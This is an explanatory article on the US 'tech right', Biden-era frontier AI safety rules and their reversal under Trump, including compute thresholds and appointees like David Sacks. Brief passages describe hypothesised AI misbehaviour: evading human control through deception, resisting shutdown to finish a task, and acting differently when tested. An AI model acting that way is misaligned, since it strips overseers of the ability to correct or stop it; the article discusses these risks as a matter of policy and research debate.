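# The "tech right" and the US federal turn against AI safety regulation in 2025

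## US rules on advanced AI before 2025

The "tech right" is a loose coalition of technologists and venture investors who moved to the Republican side, backed Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election and then helped write his policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Its members favour fast technological progress with little regulation. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the federal government abandoned much of the Biden administration's work on advanced AI safety. Congress had passed no law putting safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. Biden's administration had instead collected promises from companies, issued a long executive order and set up a small testing institute in the Commerce Department.

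### What "AI safety" meant

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier this year will probably be unremarkable in two years, which makes the category hard to define in law.

Some people worry about these models because they think advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and they want governments to build AI policy around preventing that. This existential-risk framing long predates ChatGPT. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, dates the first British worries about catastrophe to around 2012. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger. Legislators were mostly concerned with other matters. In 2018 a House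 of Lords committee considered the prospect of superintelligent machines and decided that AI's real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature", such as biased algorithms, data protection and the market power of a few big technology firms.

AI safety, as a policy aim, means keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because someone misuses them (to design a pathogen, for example), because they fail, or because people lose control of them. This covers more than existential risk, so a person can want the government to test whether models can help people make bioweapons without believing that AI will wipe out humanity.

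Fairness is a separate concern. A hiring program that marks down women, or a face-recognition error that leads to the wrong man being jailed, harms particular people now. The systems involved may also be fairly small and cheap, in which case a rule aimed at the largest models would not cover them. A civil-rights audit of a hiring program would not show whether a frontier model can help build a weapon.

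The Biden administration deliberately treated catastrophic risks and harms such as discrimination as parts of AI safety. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech at the US embassy in London, began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, which people call existential because they could endanger humanity's existence. She then asked, of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, "is that not existential for his family?" She wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals. There is a real case for this, since a government has to deal with both. But it also tied the testing of frontier models to an anti-discrimination programme that many conservatives disliked for other reasons, which gave opponents of either one grounds to attack both.

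### The company promises of July 2023

Biden's first move on frontier models was to seek voluntary commitments, which seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced at the White House on 21 July 2023. The fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to look for dangers in biology and cybersecurity. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who stole them could run the model. They would also share information about risks, let outsiders report flaws, develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content, and publish what their systems could and could not do. They promised to prioritise research on societal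 risks, including on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". The eighth commitment, to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, is uncontroversial but hard to verify.

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House's official text of the companies' promises, limited any promise about particular models to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. This excluded models already on the market. The companies also intended the promises to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

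Eight more companies signed up that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a "bridge to government action". Harris was blunter in London, where she said that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers and the public. She asked Congress for legislation, but Congress did not pass it before Biden left office, which left only what the president could do alone.

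### Biden's 2023 order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official documents, and most of those pages do not concern extinction risk. The reporting duties for AI developers, which were the subject of much of the later dispute, take up about one page. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets out eight principles, with safety and security first and equity and civil rights listed separately. The other six cover workers, consumers, privacy, competition, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad.

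Those duties applied to what Biden called "dual-use foundation models". The definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were trained on broad data and useful in many settings. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The third example is the closest the definition comes to the existential-risk framing. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against these uses.

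A company developing such a model, or intending to, had to tell the Commerce Department about

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government published its own guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy or spread itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

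Biden demanded this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry able to supply the country's defence. The act lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what the industrial base can do. The Commerce Department explained the reasoning most fully in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment already use AI, and that the most capable models will further improve those products. The department said the government therefore needs to know which companies are building such models, whether the models are reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. It said the government also needs to know about dangerous capabilities, because adversaries might use them and the defence industry would have to prepare.

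The early steps of that argument are fairly ordinary. The last is more of a stretch, because almost any hazard would count as a question about the industrial base if the defence industry might someday have to respond to it. Still, Biden used the power for what it allows, which is asking questions.

Biden also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. His authority for this came from emergency powers over foreign cyberattacks rather than the Defense Production Act.

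### Compute thresholds

The definition of a dual-use foundation model has an obvious practical problem. A company cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, and the government wanted to hear about training in advance. So Biden added a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate that number beforehand. Until Commerce wrote something better, the reporting duties applied to

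- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

These numbers are too big to mean much on their own, so suppose a company owns a cluster exactly at the reporting level and runs it at full theoretical speed. The time it needs to reach the general model threshold is

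10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds.

A million seconds is about 11.6 days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 per cent of it the same training would take about 29 days. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so the same cluster at full speed would pass it in under 17 minutes. It is probably lower because a specialised biology model could be dangerous at a much smaller size than a general one.

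The general threshold was high for its time. Commerce wrote in September 2024 that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model or cluster thresholds. The department had already sent a mandatory survey to likely developers on 26 January 2024. Its proposed rule would have required companies to file a quarterly notice covering their plans for the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. With 15 respondents, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work, which is trivial for companies of this size.

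A compute threshold is still a crude measure of risk. The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do, so a more efficient developer could build an equally dangerous model and stay under the threshold. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Commerce expected more companies to cross it as the technology advanced, which is why Biden had told the department to keep the number up to date. The 10^26 figure reappeared in California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have gone further than his order by placing safety duties on developers.

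### What the order left alone

The order required no licence to train or release a frontier model, and it gave officials no power to block a release, even if safety tests produced alarming results. Harris told her London audience that developers would have to submit their test results to the government "for review", but this did not involve government approval of the kind a new drug needs. A company that crossed the threshold had to report its training and its test results, and could then sell the model. The order set no passing mark for the tests.

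Another part of the order moved some way towards mandatory rules. Under the Federal Register text, the Department of Homeland Security was to turn existing guidance on AI risk into safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Agencies were then to take steps to make suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. The requirements would have applied to infrastructure operators, without restricting what AI companies could build.

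### The AI Safety Institute

In the week Biden signed his executive order on AI, his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). The founding announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. The institute's main job was to evaluate the most advanced models. It would also help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, give researchers places to run tests, and work with its British counterpart. Trump's Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

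NIST was a natural place for AISI because it had long developed technical standards. But the announcement gave AISI no power to demand a model from a company or block its release, and no act of Congress had created it. It depended on the companies' cooperation and on the goodwill of whoever ran the Commerce Department.

### Orders, rules and statutes

How long a federal policy lasts depends a great deal on its legal form. Congress passes a statute, usually with the president's signature, and it normally takes another statute to remove it. An agency rule comes from a department using power that Congress has given it. Under the usual procedure, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025), the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then publishes a final rule, generally at least 30 days before it takes effect. To repeal the rule,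 a new administration must normally repeat that process and give good reasons, which a court can examine. An executive order is a written directive from the president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that it can have the force of law only if it draws on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. A later president can generally revoke it without a public comment period or action by Congress.

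Presidents often reverse their predecessors' executive orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush requiring federal contractors to tell their workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it within weeks of taking office, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's.

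Biden's AI policy rested mostly on an executive order, the easiest form of policy to undo. The Commerce Department's reporting rule might have been harder to undo, but in September 2024 it was still only a proposal and not binding. The order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code.

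## Who the tech right are and how they reached the White House

### The name

In 2023 the political writer Richard Hanania gave the coalition its name in *Understanding the Tech Right*. Some of its critics already called it TESCREAL, an acronym coined by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The philosopher Émile Torres warned that these ideas were becoming a self-conscious movement. Hanania found the acronym ugly, but he agreed that something was happening in Silicon Valley, and he approved of it.

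The two names refer to different sets of people. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and many of them are among the people most worried that AI could kill everyone. The acronym lumped them with investors who would soon fight them over AI policy.

Hanania defines the tech right by its attitudes to inequality and change. In his simplified account, conservatives accept hierarchy and dislike change, while liberals do the reverse. The tech right accepts inequality and welcomes change, which makes its members natural supporters of capitalism. They think new technology is nearly always worth the disruption it causes. He also said they believe that biology strongly influences how individuals and groups fare in life. He presented this as plain scientific fact, but the claim about groups is bitterly disputed.

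Hanania acknowledged that much of this sounds like libertarianism, but he saw two main differences. Libertarians oppose almost all government spending, while the tech right often supports it for science and technology. He admitted that this was partly out of self-interest, citing the campaign to rescue depositors at Silicon Valley Bank. The tech right also wants tougher policing than many libertarian organisations do.

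Hanania thought the gap with ordinary conservatives was wider. The tech right is friendlier to legal immigration, free trade and reproductive technology. Its members are patriotic because they think America can still do great things, whereas many conservatives love the country as it is and want it to stay that way. He still expected the alliance to last, because people who pick a side tend to stop noticing its faults. He described a friend in biotechnology who refused to accept that the right was more hostile to his work than the left, and who kept inventing scenarios in which liberals banned it.

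The definition did not include opposition to the existential-risk framing. Hanania wrote that some of the tech right dismissed most other warnings of catastrophe but thought people worried about AI doom had a good argument. He had never worked in technology and relied on what the tech right's public figures wrote and on the few he knew, so his essay is better evidence of what the leading members said than of how many people agreed with them.

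### The main people

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which buys stakes in young companies and makes money if they grow. They wanted regulators to leave startups alone, especially in cryptocurrency and AI. David Sacks, an early PayPal executive who later co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures, wanted much the same thing. He also wanted America to beat China in technology and stay out of foreign wars.

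Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had more personal complaints. According to Hanania, Musk moved Tesla to Texas over California's covid rules. He bought Twitter in 2022, which Hanania regarded as the end of the left's control over online debate. Musk fits the group less well on AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in August 2024 he supported SB 1047, the California safety bill that a16z was trying to stop.

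Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the data company Palantir, had been in right-wing politics the longest. He argues that progress has slowed in the physical world while continuing in software. Hanania offers two explanations, that the easy physical inventions are gone and that governments have regulated physical things much more heavily than software. Nuclear power is the standard example of such regulation. Anyone convinced by the second explanation will naturally be alarmed by a plan to regulate software too. Thiel backed Trump in 2016. In 2022 he spent about $15 million supporting the Senate campaign of JD Vance, who had worked for one of his investment firms and who became vice president in 2025.

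Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir co-founder, worked largely on state policy. His Cicero Institute has campaigned on homelessness and against degree requirements.

These men have long-standing business ties, which can make them look more like a disciplined party than they are. In 2023 Musk, Sacks and Lonsdale backed Florida governor Ron DeSantis against Trump for the Republican nomination. Hanania thought they chose DeSantis because he was the most plausible opponent of "wokeness" other than Trump, not because he was an especially good fit for their ideas.

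Most people in technology never joined the tech right. Hanania noted that the vast majority of tech employees' donations went to Democrats, while donations from chief executives and corporate political committees were more evenly split. Employees of the largest technology companies again gave mostly to Democrats in 2024. The tech right is therefore a faction among owners and investors, and its views are not a reliable indication of what engineers think.

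### What founders believed in 2017

The best evidence on the politics of technology founders predates the split. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed people listed as founders or chief executives in 2013 by Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They ran trial surveys with some of these people, recorded their predictions, and then contacted 4,245 others in the last week of February 2017. Of these, 691 (16 per cent) responded, and the researchers excluded 88 who were neither US citizens nor residents. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

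The founders were overwhelmingly Democratic. About 75 per cent had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9 per cent had supported Trump. In a survey, 83 per cent favoured higher taxes on people making over $1 million a year, and 82 per cent favoured universal healthcare even if it raised taxes.

Their views on regulation were similar to those of Republicans. About 82 per cent thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18 per cent of Democratic donors. The clearest result comes from a question asking people to choose one of four combinations of regulation and redistribution.

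| Should the government tightly regulate business, and tax the wealthy to fund social programmes? | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% |
| Redistribute only | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% |
| Regulate only | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% |

Most founders were not libertarian, although Silicon Valley is usually described that way. Only 23.5 per cent agreed that they would like a government that did nothing except provide defence and police, a smaller share than among Democrats in the general public.

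Financial self-interest alone does not seem to explain founders' hostility to regulation. Broockman and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways. In one test, they asked half the founders whether it was fair for Uber to raise its fares when demand was high, and 93 per cent said yes. They asked the other half whether florists, in whom founders have no stake, could fairly raise prices on a holiday. 96 per cent said yes, although most of the public thought it unfair.

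This is a rather easy test, since approving of high prices for roses on holidays commits a founder to very little. A harder test compared views on regulating three technology products (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) with views on regulating finance, health insurance, and oil and gas. On a scale from 0 to 1, founders were more opposed to regulation than Democrats by 0.083 points for the non-technology industries and 0.095 points for the technology products. The difference between those gaps could easily have been chance. Computer science students at Stanford, most of whom had no companies to protect, were also less supportive of regulation than biology students there.

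Self-interest probably still matters, but the founders seem to have believed what they said. The median respondent's company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital, but this was not a survey of billionaires, and answers to a 2017 email survey cannot show what Andreessen or Musk thought in 2024. The survey does show that dislike of regulation was already common in the industry when AI policy was still a minor subject.

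Broockman and colleagues expected founders to use their growing wealth to pull the Democratic Party towards lighter regulation. Under Biden, the party instead moved towards stricter regulation, and some of the richest people in the tech industry left it.

### Why some of them turned to Trump

Hanania's explanation is mostly cultural. He argues that successful founders kept out of politics until the press turned on them, arguments about race and sex took over institutions, and San Francisco became disorderly. He thought California's lengthy covid restrictions may have been what finally pushed them into politics. This fits what many of the founders say about themselves. But all of it had happened by 2022, so it does not explain why several chose Trump in the summer of 2024.

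Policy explains the timing better, and there were four main complaints. The earliest, and the one involving the most money, was about cryptocurrency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, considered many crypto tokens to be securities, like company shares, so anyone selling them had to register and make detailed disclosures. Crypto companies answered that the rules did not fit their products and that the SEC was making policy through lawsuits. The SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, in June 2023. The agency's position directly threatened the business of a16z, which had raised billions of dollars to invest in crypto.

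Antitrust, the law against monopolies and harmful mergers, was another issue. Venture investors often get paid when a large company buys a startup, and Biden's officials were much more willing than their predecessors to challenge such purchases. A founder could support a case against Google and still want Google to be free to buy their startup.

The tax complaint concerned unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold. Biden proposed a minimum tax of 25 per cent on the total income, including unrealised gains, of people worth more than $100 million. If a founder's stake in a private company rose from $100 million to $200 million in a year, and the founder had no other income, the tax would be $25 million, even though the founder may have received no cash. If the company then failed, the gain would disappear. Biden's plan was less harsh than its opponents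 often made it sound, because it spread payments over several years and let people with mostly unsellable assets defer the tax for a charge. Congress never passed it.

AI policy was the newest complaint and, in 2024, the most speculative. Few startups were near the reporting thresholds in Biden's 2023 executive order, so investors were objecting mainly to what they thought the policy would lead to.

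In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) turned these complaints into a political programme. "Little Tech" was their term for startups, as opposed to big established companies. They wrote that "bad government policies are now the #1 threat to Little Tech" and that their firm would enter political fights only to defend it. According to the trade publication Broadband Breakfast, they wanted agencies to be more hands-off towards startups, especially in crypto and AI, and to stop the tax on unrealised gains. The publication called the document a better guide to Trump's second term than anything he or his campaign had said. That was a good guess about technology policy, but too strong a claim for subjects such as tariffs.

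The name also helped politically, because a rule that burdens startups sounds worse than one that burdens a venture firm managing tens of billions of dollars, even when it burdens both. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, pointed out that the firm's political money had gone mostly to a committee for the crypto industry. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, one of the biggest technology companies. None of this makes the argument about startups false, since fixed compliance costs do weigh more on a company of ten people than on one of 50,000. But these ties are a reason to check whether a given rule would affect small companies at all, and Biden's reporting requirements mostly did not.

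On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Trump, and Musk endorsed Trump within hours. Three days later, in *Trump Vs. Biden*, an episode of their podcast, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the two candidates on crypto, AI and tax and announced that they would support Trump.

### The disputed meeting of May 2024

In December 2024, Andreessen gave the journalist Bari Weiss a more dramatic account of his decision on her podcast, *Honestly*. He said that he and Horowitz had met Biden officials in Washington that May, and that the officials advised them not to bother funding AI startups because the government would allow only two or three large companies to build advanced AI and would keep them under close control. When the investors objected that nobody could restrict mathematics, the officials supposedly replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War.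 Andreessen said the two men left and decided to endorse Trump.

Biden officials have denied saying this. Neither side has published a recording or minutes, so the dispute rests on the accounts of people with strong reasons to remember the conversation differently.

Other evidence fits the denial better. Restricting advanced AI to two or three companies would have required the power to refuse permission to others, which Biden's order did not include. In July 2024, two months after the meeting, a Commerce Department agency published a report on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The agency advised the government to monitor these models but not to restrict them for the time being. That advice does not fit well with a plan to shut out small developers.

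Still, officials can say things in a meeting that never become policy. Someone may have speculated that training would become so expensive that only a few companies could afford it, or that the most dangerous work would someday need secrecy. An investor already worried about government control could easily have mistaken such a prediction for a threat. This is a guess, but it would explain how both sides could be honest.

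The meeting also cannot explain why a16z entered politics. Karpf recounts that in December 2023, five months before the meeting, Horowitz had announced that the firm would start donating to "techno-optimist" candidates. At most, the meeting settled which presidential candidate the two partners would back.

### Money in the 2024 election

By Karpf's count, a16z had put nearly $50 million into political action committees by July 2024. Most of it went to Fairshake, the crypto industry's main committee. Fairshake spent $10 million against Representative Katie Porter of California and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York, both Democrats, in their primaries. It helped pro-crypto candidates in both parties, so its budget should not be counted as money for Trump.

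Federal election filings show that Musk spent more than $250 million in 2024 to help Trump and other Republicans, at least five times what a16z had given by July. Most of it paid for advertising and for canvassing in the swing states. The spending bought goodwill for the whole coalition, even though Musk differed most from the other members on AI risk.

The others varied in their support. Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in June 2024. Thiel donated little that year. Horowitz told his staff in October that he would also give to groups supporting Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. He had known her for years, but said the firm's views on policy had not changed.

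In October 2024, Hanania wrote in *The Catturd to Silicon Valley Billionaire Pipeline Must Be Broken* (2024) that he had expected the tech right to make conservatives smarter. He now thought conservative circles were making clever businessmen more gullible, since several of those who supported Trump regularly fell for fake news and conspiracy theories.

### Posts in the administration

Hanania was roughly right in his first essay, where he doubted that members of the tech right would win many elections and predicted that they would have influence by funding politicians and perhaps by taking jobs in the federal bureaucracy.

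Trump named Sacks his AI and crypto "czar" in December 2024. A czar is a White House coordinator who needs no Senate confirmation and has little legal authority of his own, so his power depends on access to the president. Sacks had plenty of access. The Information describes him standing beside Trump in the Oval Office at the signing of an early order on AI. Trump asked him whether the order would put the country at the forefront, and Sacks assured him it would.

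Sacks served as a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who may keep outside jobs. Such employees may work no more than 130 days in any 12-month period, according to the Reuters reporter Nandita Bose. That is roughly half of a normal working year, which has about 250 days. Because the limit counts only days worked, Sacks could hold the post for more than a year.

Several other appointees had links to the same investors:

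- Sriram Krishnan left a partnership at a16z to become senior White House policy adviser on AI. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, credits him with shaping the AI Action Plan, the administration's policy plan of July 2025.
- Michael Kratsios became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He had once been chief of staff at Thiel's investment firm, and had worked on technology policy in Trump's first term.
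- Scott Kupor, a longtime managing partner at a16z, became director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who wrote about AI for think tanks and in his own newsletter, joined Kratsios's office in April 2025. He helped draft the AI Action Plan and left that August, a few weeks after its publication. People like Ball and Kratsios make the coalition's boundaries hard to define. Both favoured light regulation, but Kratsios had already served Trump, and Ball had no venture fund to protect.

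### Investments and ethics waivers

Sacks remained a partner at Craft Ventures while he advised the president, and his critics thought this disqualified him. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, says that Sacks, a venture capitalist with extensive AI and crypto investments, was steering Trump's AI policy to the benefit of industry.

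A federal criminal law bars government employees, including special government employees, from taking part personally and substantially in a matter that directly affects their own financial interests. Taking part is itself the offence, so prosecutors do not have to show that the employee acted out of greed. The official who appointed the employee can waive the ban after deciding that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's work.

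The White House gave Sacks waivers for both crypto and AI in 2025. According to the crypto waiver, he and his firm had already sold more than $200 million of crypto-related investments, of which about $85 million was his own. When newspapers examined his remaining holdings later that year, a White House spokeswoman said he had dealt with potential conflicts, and his own spokeswoman called the accusation false.

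The sales count in Sacks's favour, since someone who wanted only to profit from a crypto-friendly government would probably not have sold beforehand. The waivers are weaker evidence, because the White House that wanted him in the job also decided whether his investments mattered. An AI investor's interests are also hard to separate from AI policy, because a looser rule on chips or models can raise the value of a whole portfolio without naming any company in it. Bose notes, for example, that Sacks oversaw a loosening of Biden-era limits on AI chip shipments to China.

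None of this shows that he gave any particular advice for money. He had publicly argued for light regulation for years, and he might well have given the same advice with no investments. But the law exists because outsiders can rarely tell whether an official's investments influenced his advice.

### The science council and the *All-In* podcast

Sacks stepped down as czar on 26 March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts, and said the new role would let him make recommendations beyond AI. The White House had named the council's first members the day before in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that Kratsios would be the other co-chair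 and that the members included Andreessen, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Meta and Nvidia are among the largest of the incumbents that Andreessen had set Little Tech against less than two years earlier.

The council can only advise, but Sacks's influence did not depend much on his title. Basu describes him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to Trump (*The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, 2026). CBS News still called him a top Trump adviser on AI in September 2026 (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

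Basu attributes much of the coalition's reach to *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks hosts with three other investors. One of them, David Friedberg, also sits on the science council, and another, Chamath Palihapitiya, is a prominent Trump supporter. The third, Jason Calacanis, frequently criticises Trump over Iran and inflation but shares the others' enthusiasm for AI. Brad Gerstner, who often fills in for the hosts, helped conceive Trump Accounts, the administration's investment accounts for children.

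The podcast also gives the group direct access to the president. In September 2026, safety warnings from Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, provoked a reaction in Washington. The hosts spent much of their next episode portraying that reaction as an organised "doomer" campaign. Three days later, Huang interrupted a live interview at the podcast's annual summit to take a call from Trump, who told a cheering audience that fears of AI catastrophe were a "hoax".

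Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, defended these relationships to Basu. He said Trump had always listened to "a variety of opinions" from experts, and that his open communication with technology leaders, whom the Biden administration had "castigated", was a major reason America's technological lead had widened. Desai has a point, since a government that never spoke to AI companies would make bad AI policy. But he did not address the separate complaint that some of the advisers own stakes in what they advise on.

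### The czar's post since October 2026

Krishnan left the White House at the end of June 2026, after Sacks had left. According to South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026), he gave no reason in the post announcing his departure but said he wanted to work on the large challenges AI posed for America. Constantin reports that Krishnan planned to start an AI policy institution outside government.

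The administration had no czar for several months. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reports that in September Trump promised a new group on AI and again called the fear of superintelligence a hoax. Basu listed Palihapitiya among the people whose names were circulating to run the group.

On 4 October Trump went outside the podcast's circle and named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead what he now called the "Super Intelligence Force". NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes that Clayton had previously been the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan and chairman of the SEC. He is in one respect a surprising successor to Sacks, because the SEC sued the crypto company Ripple in December 2020, in the last days of Clayton's chairmanship. That was one of the cases that made the crypto industry fear the agency.

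The coalition is still represented in the new group. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Kupor as a member, alongside Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, says the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and work out what the federal government should be responsible for. That puts the deadline at about the start of February 2027.

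## Their case against treating AI as an existential risk

The people who shaped Trump's AI policy had been arguing about AI catastrophe for years before any of them had a say in government. They mostly agree that governments should not build policy around the chance of AI killing everyone, but their reasons differ and sometimes conflict. Marc Andreessen thinks people who fear this misunderstand what software is. Peter Thiel takes the fear seriously but is more frightened of what governments might do about it.

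### Andreessen's "category error"

Andreessen made his case in June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He rejected four common fears about AI: that it will kill us all, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, and cause crippling inequality. He accepted a fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things.

His answer to the first was that billions of years of evolution primed animals to fight for survival, and nothing like that happened to AI. He described AI as mathematics running on computers that people build, own and control, so it has no motives and "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". He called the idea that it might decide to kill us a "category error", which means applying an idea to the wrong sort of thing.

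Andreessen is right that nobody should expect software to have an animal's instincts. His answer would be a good one if the worry were that a chatbot might one day start hating people.

Most of the researchers he was answering worry about a risk that doesn't depend on AI being alive or having desires. They say a system has a goal if it selects its actions by how well they bring about some result, as a heat-seeking missile does when it follows an aircraft. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others add that a capable system will usually do better at almost any task with more computing power, money and access, and worse if somebody switches it off. It could therefore resist its owners without fearing death, because being switched off would leave its task unfinished.

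Andreessen's remaining claim is that people control AI. The two sides disagree about whether people will still control it when it is much more capable, and the fact that AI is made of code does not settle that. His prediction in the same essay that AI would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world" makes that question more important.

The reply removes his reason for refusing to consider that AI might kill people, but it doesn't show that AI will. It leaves open how capable these systems will become and how far their goals will stray from what their makers intended. His view was more natural in 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered a question and then stopped. Companies now sell agents that work on a task for hours and choose their own steps.

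### Whether anyone can test the fear

Andreessen also thought the fear was unscientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were getting into a danger zone. He complained that the usual answer was "You can't prove it won't happen!"

This was a fair challenge, and his question about the danger zone is still hard to answer. Nobody can study losing to a superhuman AI by experiment, but the same is true of a full nuclear war, and governments prepare for that by studying the parts they can. Researchers can likewise test whether AI models pursue a task by forbidden means, whether they behave differently when they suspect a test, and how much AI research they can do without help. The fear of AI would deserve less attention than it gets if these tests had found that models did neither of the first two things and could do very little research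 on their own.

Andreessen's own forecast, that AI will not destroy the world, is no easier to test than the pessimists' predictions. His complaint that their predictions are untestable is also hard to reconcile with David Sacks's announcement two years later that the pessimists' predictions had failed, since a prediction can fail only if it is testable.

### The cult charge

Andreessen then offered three explanations for why people held a belief he considered so extreme. He thought some of the people building AI were boasting, because warning that your invention may end the world implies that it is important. Others, he argued, were paid to worry. He described the rest as members of a cult that resembled older religious movements expecting an apocalypse followed by a purified world.

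The first explanation has some merit. In May 2023, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the "risk of extinction from AI", and their companies kept building it. Andreessen advised watching what such people do and ignoring what they say. The leaders could answer that someone less careful would build it if they stopped, but they would also say this if they were not very worried.

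Still, people's motives only help to decide whom to trust. A claim can be true even if the people who believe it are paid, vain or strange. Financial interest is also at least as strong a reason to doubt a venture investor with a stake in AI companies as it is to doubt a researcher at a charity.

The cult charge referred to one real and alarming proposal. Andreessen wrote that the believers wanted airstrikes on data centres. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for two decades, had argued that March for an international ban on training very powerful models. He wanted governments to be willing to enforce it by bombing a data centre that broke the rules. That policy is extreme, but he was asking states to enforce a treaty, not inviting his readers to commit violence. Many people who share some of his fears reject his remedy.

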